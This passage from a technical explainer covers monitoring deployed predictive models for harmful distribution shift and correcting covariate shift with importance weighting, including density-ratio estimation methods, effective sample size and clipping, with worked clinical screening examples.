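Only the first term, the share of cases the monitor flags, is observable in the target. The method replaces the second term, the flagged-but-correct share, with its value in the source and drops the third, the unflagged-but-wrong share. If the monitor flags 30% of target cases, and 10% of source cases were flagged but correct, the estimated lower bound on the target error is 20%. A confidence sequence then allows for sampling error. The bound is valid as long as the flagged-but-correct share hasn't grown from source to target by more than the target's unflagged-but-wrong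 share. Nobody can check this condition without target labels.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this bound with a tolerance of five points. As they added more and more noise to images, it stayed close to a bound computed from true labels. When the noise was heavy from the start, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tried. It did not go off on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When they made a model collapse by having it adapt much too fast, the monitor detected this soon afterwards. However, the assumption failed for a model that did not adapt and received very noisy images. The uncertainty signal was also too weak for methods that adapt only a network's last layer. A signal based on distances between inputs and classes worked better for those methods.

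A few true labels make the assumption unnecessary. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the unlabelled cases and use the true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimated risk is

average loss by model labels, on unlabelled cases
+ average of (true loss − loss by model labels), on labelled cases

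Suppose a second model's labels imply that the screening model is wrong for 12% of 1,500 patients. The clinic knows the true labels for another 100 patients. The screening model's error on those patients is 15%, but the second model's labels imply 11%, which is 4 percentage points too low. Adding those 4 points to the 12% gives an estimate of 16%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is. A good second model makes it less noisy, which allows an earlier alarm. The full method gives the second model's labels less weight when they have not been helping.

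Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In an image task with increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. Their alarm came at about step 760, while sequential monitoring on the true labels alone raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm during the run.

In another task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the extra model labels and step 530 without them. The average alarm time depended on the labelling model, ranging from step 450 for GPT-4.1, the strongest, to step 509 for the weakest. The extra labels cut the delay by about a fifth in the image task and an eighth in the language task, which is useful but modest. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of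 a false alarm, and lowering that chance would make every method slower.

### When the data are damaged too

Inputs can also change because the records are faulty. Suppose a music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening drops. Users may really be listening less, and then more of them will leave. Or a program may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros. Those users are no more likely to leave than before, but the model is receiving false inputs. The fault looks like a concept shift because the chance of leaving has changed among users with zero recorded activity.

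In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show why the cause of a change matters. They used two existing methods to estimate a model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting weights the source examples so that their inputs match the target data, which is suitable when the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs target inputs with labelled source examples and uses their labels, which is suitable when records have been damaged. The table gives the average error of each method's estimate of the F1 score, a measure of performance between 0 and 1.

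| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity set to zero for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the cause it assumes. When both changes happened, it was better to assume that performance had not changed.

Counterfactual model testing recreates both changes on old data with known labels. Engineers use the system's logs to find out what went wrong and how often, and damage the old records in the same way. They then reweight the records to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and score the model's predictions against the known labels. To estimate how much a repair would help, they run the test again with one fault undone.

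Leest and colleagues tested this method on twelve public datasets and three time-ordered datasets, adding simulated faults. When values were missing, their estimates of accuracy on the twelve datasets were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a loan default model with missing values, assuming no change did slightly better than their method.

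They also simulated twelve weeks at the streaming service, with five faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but repairing this would hardly have helped. The test correctly identified a changed payment code as the fault whose repair would have helped most. In week 8, the share of users leaving nearly doubled for an unknown reason, and the test missed the sharp drop in performance. The estimates also got worse as more faults went unidentified, so the method depends on good logs.

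### Monitoring medical AI

A hospital that wants to monitor a model has to consider which labels it will get and how soon.

| Method | Target labels | Wait before an alarm | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | None | About ten inputs, plus training time | p(y\|x) is unchanged |
| Sequential risk monitoring | A regular supply | Label delay, plus time for the bound to narrow | Independent cases, bounded loss |
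| Testing by betting | One after each prediction | Label delay, plus time for the wealth to grow | Bounded loss |
| Uncertainty-based monitoring | None | Time for the bound to narrow | Uncertainty still separates right from wrong predictions |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few at each step | Label delay, plus a somewhat shorter time for the bound to narrow | Independent cases, bounded loss, representative labelled cases |
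| Counterfactual model testing | None | One batch of inputs | Known faults, and unaffected features that capture the change in population |

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Existing checks are often manual and sporadic, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a problem. Dolin and colleagues limit their monitoring proposal to predictive models, such as those for diagnosis and risk scoring, and exclude generative ones.

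Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital first test for a change in the data. If it finds one, it collects labels and tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful tolerance. This order saves labels, but Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on high-dimensional data can have low power. If the first test misses a harmful shift, the second never takes place. It seems safer to also label a small random sample of cases all the time.

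Dolin and colleagues also recommend a fixed minimum level of performance. Without one, if a hospital updates its baseline every year, a model could lose a little accuracy each year without the loss ever exceeding the tolerance. They prefer testing to letting models update themselves continuously, because regulators need reproducible versions and an update can lower accuracy without anyone noticing.

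Average performance can hide harm to a particular group. If older patients remained a fifth of all patients and the screening model's error on them rose from 20% to 30%, the overall error would rise only from 8% to 10%, which is within a two-point tolerance. Dolin and colleagues suggest also testing whether the joint distribution of patients' features and the model's mistakes has changed. This test can detect a problem in one group even when the average is stable, but it needs labelled cases from that group, and a small group provides few.

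## How does reweighting correct for covariate shift?

A clinic that measures its model's error directly has to wait until it learns who was ill. If the change is a covariate shift and there is overlap, it can estimate the error sooner from the developers' labelled data, by counting some of the developers' patients more than others. The importance weight of an input is the ratio of its target density to its source density:

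w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

An input that is twice as common at the clinic as in the developers' data has a weight of 2.

### The reweighting identity

The target risk is the average loss over the target distribution. For inputs with separate values, it is a sum over every x and y:

R_target(f) = Σ p_target(x) p_target(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

Covariate shift means that p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target, so p_source(y|x) can replace p_target(y|x). Overlap means that p_source(x) is above zero wherever p_target(x) is, so dividing by it is safe and p_target(x) equals p_source(x) w(x). The two substitutions give

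R_target(f) = Σ p_source(x) p_source(y|x) w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) = E_source[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]

The right-hand side is an average over the source distribution, so we can estimate it from labelled source data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) connects this to importance sampling, an older technique for estimating an average over a distribution that is hard to sample from.

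In the screening example, older patients make up 20% of the developers' 10,000 test patients and 70% of the clinic's.

| | Test patients | Mistakes | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 8,000 | 400 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Older | 2,000 | 400 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | | 10,000 | 1,550 (15.5%) |

The weighted error is 15.5%, which is the clinic's true error rate. The calculation uses the ages of the clinic's patients but none of their diagnoses.

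If p(y|x) has changed as well, the correct weight is w(x) multiplied by p_target(y|x)/p_source(y|x), and calculating the second factor requires target labels. A lack of overlap causes a different error. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are over 90 and the developers tested nobody that old. The weighted average then leaves these patients out, and the clinic's true error could be up to 10 percentage points higher than the estimate. The true weights would average 0.9 over the source instead of 1, which would reveal the gap, but some common ways of estimating weights hide it by forcing the average to be about 1.

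Some information is still available without overlap if the loss changes gradually from one input to the next. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) derives the bound

R_target(f) ≤ R_source(f) + K × W

Here K is the fastest rate at which the expected loss changes with distance between inputs, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one input distribution into the other. This gives only an upper limit, and K has to be assumed for inputs in regions without labels.

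Under label shift, the identity uses the weights p_target(y)/p_source(y) instead. In the earlier pneumonia example, the detector flags 5.9% of patients in January, which implies that 5% are sick. Only 0.1% were sick in the summer data, so each sick patient in that data gets a weight of 50 and each healthy one about 0.95.

### Retraining a model

So far the weights have only corrected an estimate. The model has stayed the same and is still wrong for 20% of older patients. Developers can also use the weights to train a new model, by choosing the f that minimises the weighted loss on the source sample:

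(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Reweighting can help when the model family is misspecified. No model in the family can then fit every input well, and the weights make training favour a model that fits the inputs that are common in the target distribution.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* gives a standard example. The true relation is y = −x + x³, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the models are straight lines. Source inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

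The curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises on either side. Almost 95% of target inputs lie in the falling part, but more than 40% of source inputs lie to the right of it. For normally distributed inputs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the line with the smallest squared error has the slope

−1 + 3(μ² + σ²)

This is 0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target, so the best line for the source slopes the wrong way for the target. The source line's mean squared error on the target is 0.29, compared with 0.094 for the target's own best line. Noise alone accounts for 0.09 of each error.

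The importance weight is about 2.7 at x = 0, 0.4 at x = 0.5 and 0.01 at x = 1, so the points on the right have almost no effect on a weighted fit. With enough source data, the fit approaches the line with slope −0.73, even though every label comes from the source.

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, simulated this example with 100 source and 100 target points. The unweighted line predicted the target very poorly, and weighting improved the predictions. Over 100 trials, their estimated weights did better than the true density ratio. This can happen because the true ratio corrects only for the difference between the two distributions, while estimated weights can also correct for chance differences between the particular samples.

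Reweighting could not have helped in the earlier example of fitting a line to y = x², where the inputs shifted from the range 0 to 1 to the range 1 to 2. The ranges don't overlap, so every source point has a weight of zero.

If the family in Shimodaira's example included cubic curves, weighted and unweighted training would both approach the true curve as the amount of data grew. Some people therefore argue that a flexible enough model doesn't need weights, and modern neural networks have made this question more pressing. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, reply that an overly flexible model fits the noise in a limited sample. Developers still have to choose how much flexibility to allow, and they usually choose by source error, which is the wrong measure under covariate shift.

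### Estimating the weights with a classifier

With two age groups, the clinic can find the weights by counting. Real records have many features, and most combinations occur only once, so the clinic has to estimate the weights with a statistical model.

One approach reuses the domain classifier from shift detection. Pool n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier gives

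P(target|x) = n_T p_target(x) / (n_S p_source(x) + n_T p_target(x))

The odds are this probability divided by one minus it, which comes to (n_T/n_S) w(x). Therefore

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) × P(target|x) / (1 − P(target|x))

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and the developers have 10,000. The pool contains 700 older patients from the clinic and 2,000 from the developers, so the odds that an older patient came from the clinic are 0.35. Because the developers' sample is ten times larger, every weight must be multiplied by 10, which gives older patients the correct weight of 3.5.

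A classifier used to estimate the weights must give accurate probabilities, whereas one used to detect shift only needs to beat guessing. Logistic regression, a common choice, assumes that the log odds are a linear function of the features. In Shimodaira's example, the logarithm of w(x) is about 1.01 − 2x − 3.56x², so logistic regression can represent the weights exactly if its features include both x and x², but not if x is the only feature.

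The method fails when the classifier can tell source from target almost perfectly, as with the blood samples from students and older patients, because nearly all source examples then get weights close to zero. For distant distributions, Kimura and Hino describe a technique that creates a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiplies the ratios together. Each ratio is easier to estimate, but the technique cannot supply labels for a region where the source has none.

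### Why not estimate the two densities?

Another way to get the weights is to estimate p_source and p_target separately and divide p_target by p_source. Huang and colleagues object that a small error in p_source can cause a large error in the weight. If the true source density at a point is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, the weight doubles. They add that learning two whole distributions may be wasteful when only their ratio matters.

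The ratio can be much simpler than either density. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues simulated source inputs from a standard normal distribution and moved the target's mean by one unit along the first coordinate. The true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½), which depends only on that coordinate in any number of dimensions. With 100 source points and 1,000 target points, the error from dividing two density estimates rose sharply as the number of dimensions increased from 1 to 20. Methods that estimated the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors if their settings were suitable.

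### Three direct methods

Kernel mean matching, the method of Huang and colleagues, chooses a weight βᵢ for each source example so that the weighted source looks like the target. It minimises

‖(1/n_S) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_T) Σ Φ(tⱼ)‖²

where the xᵢ are source inputs, the tⱼ are target inputs, and Φ maps an input to the features implied by a kernel. This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted source and the target, so a quantity that detects shifts also serves to correct them. The weights have to lie between 0 and an upper limit, and their average has to be close to 1. For a suitable kernel and whole distributions instead of samples, the solution is exactly the density ratio.

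The second method is KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure of Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues. It models the weight as a function ŵ(x), a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on up to 100 target points. Multiplying ŵ(x) by the source density should give the target density, so KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true target density and this product. That amounts to maximising

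(1/n_T) Σ log ŵ(tⱼ), subject to (1/n_S) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 and ŵ ≥ 0

The objective increases when the weights are larger where target inputs occur. The weights can't grow everywhere because their average is constrained, so they have to shrink where source inputs are common and target inputs are rare.

Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared difference between ŵ and the true w over the source. The true w is unknown, but expanding the square removes the need for it, because the source average of ŵ(x)w(x) equals the target average of ŵ(x). This leaves

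(1/2n_S) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (1/n_T) Σ ŵ(tⱼ)

In the screening example, ŵ has two values, a for younger patients and b for older ones. The objective, ½(0.8a² + 0.2b²) − (0.3a + 0.7b), is smallest at a = 0.375 and b = 3.5. KLIEP gives the same answer here, and the methods only differ when the inputs are more complicated and the samples limited. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, simplified least-squares fitting so that the weights come from solving one system of linear equations. In their simulations, this method was about as accurate as logistic regression and 5 to 10 times faster, including the time to choose settings.

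Better weights don't always improve predictions much. Huang and colleagues drew biased training sets from public datasets, and kernel mean matching beat unweighted training in all 23 experiments. In some of these experiments, the selection depended on the labels, which violates the covariate shift assumption. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues got weaker results on nine other tasks, each with 100 training examples. The table gives the average error relative to unweighted training.

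| Source of the weights | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, three kernel widths | 0.98, 1.00 and 1.20 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 |

KLIEP reduced the error by only 6% on average, and several alternatives increased it. Kernel mean matching's results depended heavily on the kernel width, which the method has no built-in way to choose. Kanamori and colleagues found that the method also did poorly in simulations when the width was set to the median distance between points, a popular default.

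### Choosing between models

Developers usually choose between models by cross-validation. They split the labelled data into k parts, train on all but one, measure the loss on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Under covariate shift, this estimates the source risk, so it can favour a model that does worse on the target data.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. If each example is left out in turn, the score is

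(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i. That example is new to f₋ᵢ, so the reweighting identity applies, and the score equals on average the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss, model family and training method, but it assumes that the weights are known and that p(y|x) is unchanged.

Developers can choose how strongly to weight the training data. Full weights can make a fit unstable when a few examples carry most of the total weight, so developers may replace w(x) with w(x)^λ, for λ between 0 and 1. In the screening example, λ = 0.5 brings the weights closer together, from 0.375 and 3.5 to about 0.61 and 1.87.

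Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller tested this by fitting a line to a curve, with 150 source points centred on 1 and a target centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose λ, 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose it, and 0.069 when the best λ was chosen in hindsight. In a simulated classification problem, the corresponding error rates were 13.2%, 10.8% and 9.0%.

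They also tested weighting on 14 recordings from a brain–computer interface, which lets people control a device through electrical signals measured on the scalp. These signals change between sessions. They trained the classifier on one session, using unlabelled signals from the first half of a later session to compute the weights, and then predicted the second half. When they chose λ by weighted cross-validation, weighted training beat unweighted training on five recordings, lost on one and tied on eight. The largest improvement was a fall in the error rate from 22.5% to 17.5%. For each person, weighting tended to help more when the signals had changed more.

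Weighted cross-validation doesn't always choose a good model, because an estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. It also can't choose the settings of the weight estimator, because its score depends on those weights. KLIEP and least-squares fitting avoid this problem by cross-validating their own objectives, which need no labels.

### Guarantees for efficient algorithms

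These methods were in use long before anyone proved how much data most of them need. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) study how to estimate the target average of an unknown function to within an error ε, using labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The function takes values between −1 and 1, and could be a fixed model's loss, for example.

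Kernel mean matching already had a guarantee, but only for functions that are smooth in the sense defined by the kernel. Adil and Błasiok point out that a simpler method has a guarantee of the same order. It learns the function from the source data and averages the predictions over the target inputs. For the clinic, this means learning that the error is 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, then weighting those rates by the clinic's proportions of younger and older patients, which again gives 15.5%. The existing theory therefore doesn't explain why kernel mean matching often does better in practice.

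Their own results allow any bounded function, however irregular, and restrict the distributions instead. The most surprising result concerns the method that everyone advised against, estimating the two densities separately and dividing them. Suppose w(x) stays below B/4 for all but a share ε of the target. An algorithm can then use this method, giving zero weight to any example whose estimated ratio is above B, and a constant multiple of B²/ε² labelled examples is enough. Because no weight exceeds B, an error in the source density can distort the answer by at most B times as much, so learning that density B times more accurately makes up for it.

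This requires distributions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, such as Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. It doesn't help with general-purpose density estimates in 20 dimensions, which may need far too much data to become accurate enough. For two nearby Gaussians in d dimensions, about d²/ε² examples are enough, or d/ε² if both are known to have independent coordinates with variance 1.

Adil and Błasiok also give the first full guarantee for weights from logistic regression. It holds when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson families. With kernel logistic regression, only the logarithm of the density ratio has to be well behaved, and the densities can be arbitrarily complicated. In the general bound, the amount of data needed grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error would take 256 times as much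 data. This bound is probably pessimistic, since they prove a much better rate for the simple Gaussian case.

If a share 2ε of the target has weights above B, any algorithm needs on the order of B/ε labelled examples, even if it knows both densities exactly. For example, when ε = 0.01 and B = 100, the high-weight region contains 2% of the target but less than 0.02% of the source, so on average it takes more than 5,000 labelled source examples to get even one from that region.

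## When do importance weights stop helping?

Importance weights give the right answer on average, but if a few examples have very large weights, the answer from any one sample can be far off. In the screening example, an older patient has a weight of 3.5 and a younger one 0.375, so one older patient counts about as much as nine younger ones. Older patients make up a fifth of the developers' patients but carry 70% of the total weight.

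The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff equals n, and if one weight is far larger than the rest combined, n_eff is close to 1. In a sample of 1,000 of the developers' patients, 800 are younger and have a weight of 0.375 each, and 200 are older and have a weight of 3.5 each. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5² = 2,562.5, so n_eff is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390. Reweighting therefore reduces the clinic's effective sample size by about 60%.

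The formula is an approximation because it uses only the weights and ignores the losses. Here the older patients have both larger weights and more variable losses, so the weighted estimate is really about as precise as one from 325 of the clinic's own patients, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

As the sample grows, n_eff/n approaches 1 divided by the mean squared weight over the source. The logarithm of the mean squared weight is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020, *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*). The effective sample size therefore shrinks exponentially as this divergence grows.

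### A shift between two Gaussians

Suppose the source is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has mean m and the same variance. The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and

E_source[w²] = exp(−m²) × E_source[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

| Shift m | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 source examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
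| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1 |

At m = 3, half of the target inputs are above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 source inputs are. The effective sample size calculated from the sample itself is usually too high. By my rough calculation, a typical sample would give about 40 instead of 1, because the inputs that contribute most to the mean squared weight are around x = 6, and a sample of this size almost never contains one.

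A low calculated value therefore reliably indicates a problem, but a moderate value is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which several versions of weighted training consistently underestimated the target error. One reason could be that the samples contained no extreme weights, because a sample without them usually gives too small a total.

When coordinates are independent, the overall mean squared weight is the product of the mean squared weights for each coordinate. A shift of 0.5 in one coordinate is mild, but the same shift in each of 100 coordinates gives a mean squared weight of exp(25), or about 72 billion. It would then take about 72 billion source examples to match one target example. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features never raises the effective sample size in the large-sample limit.

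The spread of the distributions matters too. If the target has variance σ_T² and the source σ_S², the mean squared weight is the area under p_target(x)²/p_source(x), which in the tails behaves like

exp(x²/(2σ_S²) − x²/σ_T²)

This area is finite only if the target variance σ_T² is less than twice the source variance σ_S². Otherwise, the variance of the weights is infinite, and n_eff/n tends to zero as the sample grows. Even when the target variance is only 1.5 times the source variance, a formula in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) implies that the weights have a finite variance but no finite third moment, so extreme weights are still fairly common.

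Importance weights work much better when the source is wider than the target. If the source has a standard deviation of 2 and the target has 1, no weight exceeds 2, and 10,000 source examples are about as informative as 6,600 target examples. Developers who can choose what data to collect should therefore make the source wider than the expected target.

### A bound for trained models

The effective sample size describes an estimate for one fixed model. Training is harder, because it searches for the model with the lowest weighted loss and may find one that merely happens to do well on a few dominant examples. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give a bound that covers every model in a family at once. For losses between 0 and 1 and known positive weights, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the family satisfies

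R_target(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2^(5/4) × √(E_source[w²]) × [(p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

Here R̂_w(f) is the weighted average loss on n source examples, and p is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. The mean squared weight appears again, so a larger value loosens the guarantee for training as well as making an estimate less precise.

The bound requires only that the weights have a finite mean square, not that they have a maximum. This matters because even a tiny shift can make the weights unbounded. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post, gives the example of two Gaussians with equal variance whose means are 0.05 apart. The weight grows without limit as x increases, but inputs with large weights are extremely rare in both distributions, and the mean squared weight is only 1.0025.

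The bound is numerically very loose. With the developers' 10,000 patients, a family with p = 1, and δ = 5%, it allows the target error to exceed the weighted error by 33 percentage points. Halving that margin would take more than six times as much data. But the gap between weighted and true error does depend on the mean squared weight. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound: if the weights have a maximum and some further conditions hold, the largest gap is at least √((E_source[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with some fixed probability.

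A simulated classification task in two dimensions illustrates the threshold. The source and target were each a mixture of two Gaussians, and they shared one centre. Weighted training succeeded fairly quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the threshold of 0.71. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

### Without overlap

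All these calculations assume overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in the new data can also occur in the source, because weighting can't supply inputs that the source lacks. Cortes and colleagues mention credit scoring, where a lender knows which of its customers defaulted but not which of the applicants it rejected would have.

Suppose a lender accepts the 60% of applicants above a fixed credit score and wants to estimate the default rate among all applicants. The accepted customers all have the same weight, 0.6, so 10,000 loans have an effective sample size of 10,000. But the data include no loan outcomes for the other 40%. If 3% of the accepted customers default, the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.8% to 41.8%. The effective sample size measures only how uneven the weights are, so it can't show whether part of the target population is missing from the data.

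Suppose the lender also accepts a random 1% of the applicants below the cut-off. Of 10,000 loans, about 66 go to these applicants. Each of those loans has a weight of about 60, which lowers the effective sample size to about 400. The data are still more useful than before, because the weighted estimate now covers every applicant.

### Clipping, flattening and relative weights

When there is overlap but the weights are too uneven, developers can make them more even. This reduces the variance, but the estimate is no longer right on average.

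Clipping replaces any weight above a limit θ with θ, so it counts the most under-represented inputs too little. Flattening uses the weights w(x)^λ described earlier. Relative weights, which Kimura and Hino describe as more stable to compute, compare the target with a mixture of the two distributions:

w_α(x) = p_target(x) / ((1 − α) p_source(x) + α p_target(x))

No relative weight can exceed 1/α. Setting α = 0 gives the usual weights, and setting α = 1 gives equal weights. The table shows each method's estimate from 1,000 of the developers' patients, normalized by the total weight. The true error at the clinic is 15.5%.

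| Weights | Younger | Older | Expected estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.375 | 3.5 | 15.5% | 390 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.375 | 2 | 13.6% | 537 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 11.5% | 747 |
| Relative, α = 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.56 | 11.2% | 774 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 8.0% | 1,000 |

Whether full or clipped weights work better depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 patients, the full weights have a root-mean-square error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the clipped weights. With 100 patients, the error is about 6.4 points for the full weights and 5.6 for the clipped ones, so clipping is more accurate despite its bias.

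The evidence on clipping is mixed. In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. Sorting the weights into groups and giving each example its group's average weight worked better than clipping, and the model learned faster than with full weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a well-chosen clipping limit can speed up learning in kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of fitting curves. If the model family is misspecified, though, more data won't remove the bias from weights that stay clipped or flattened.

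### Averaging over degrees of correction

Weighted cross-validation can choose λ, but it picks a single value based on a small, noisy sample. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) instead fit a model for each of several values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and average the fitted models. They choose each model's share of the average by minimising the squared distance, on target inputs, between the average's predictions and those of the fully weighted model, plus a penalty for variance. The fully weighted model is nearly unbiased but noisy.

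The theory covers linear models with a fixed number of features, squared loss and bounded density ratios. That excludes the Gaussian example above, where the ratio is unbounded even for a small shift. If the model family is misspecified, the method does as well in large samples as the best possible average of the same models. If the family is well specified, the unweighted model is the best of them, and the method's average consists almost entirely of that model, provided that the variance penalty grows with the sample size.

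Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth records, using labelled records from 2016 to predict the weights of babies born in 2024. The predictors included the mother's age, health and smoking. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded the lowest in the same trial, averaged over 1,000 trials and measured in hundredths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 labelled records | 100 | 150 | 200 |
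|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| λ chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping hardly helped. Averaging did best, but the differences are tiny in practice. With 200 records, it beat the unweighted model by about 0.0004 square kilograms, while the variance of birth weights is roughly 0.3. In simulations with a misspecified family, the unweighted model was competitive when data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell.

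### Weighting in fewer dimensions

In the example with 100 shifted coordinates, suppose the label depends only on the first one. If the model also uses only that coordinate, weights based on it alone are enough to correct the model's risk. Leaving the other 99 coordinates out of the weights removes the variance their shifts added. The mean squared weight falls from exp(25) to exp(0.25), and the effective sample size of 10,000 examples rises from less than one to about 7,800.

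Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, use this idea when nobody knows which features matter. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a network on labelled source data to compress each input x into a short list of numbers, R(x).
2. Estimate the density ratio between source and target for R(x) instead of x.
3. Train a predictor on R(x) using these weights.

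The main condition is that R is sufficient, meaning that once R(x) is known, the rest of x gives no more information about the label. The new weight is then the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same R(x). This averaging leaves the target risk unchanged and can reduce the variance of the weighted loss but never increase it.

If R is not sufficient, the method can introduce a bias that weighting can't fix. Suppose R keeps a patient's smoking habits but drops their age. Smokers at the clinic are older than smokers in the developers' data, so the chance of disease given R(x) differs between the two groups, and the covariate shift assumption no longer holds for R(x).

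Jiao and colleagues also prove bounds on the error for neural networks, assuming a sufficient R, smooth relations and density ratios with an upper limit and a positive lower limit. If R(x) contains d numbers and the smoothness is β, the bound for n examples shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Weighting the original inputs replaces d with their full dimension. For β = 1, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data when d = 2, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much when weighting original inputs with 100 dimensions. These are upper bounds on the error, so the real difference in the data needed may be smaller.

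In their experiments, latent weighting had the highest accuracy of four variants on all six datasets. On blood donor data, for example, it reached 74%, compared with 66% for weights from the original inputs, 63% for the same representation without weights, and 51% for original weights without a representation. The experiments used flattened weights, which the theory doesn't cover.

The advantage largely disappeared with pretrained networks. Jiao and colleagues used photographs of ten kinds of object from four collections, training on three and testing on the fourth. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, latent weighting reached 86%, 77%, 83% and 100% on the four test collections. Ordinary training without weights reached 96%, 88%, 100% and 92%, doing better on three of the four. The collections may differ by more than a covariate shift, in which case the theory would not apply, but developers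 often face shifts of this kind.

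## Does a flexible enough model still need reweighting?

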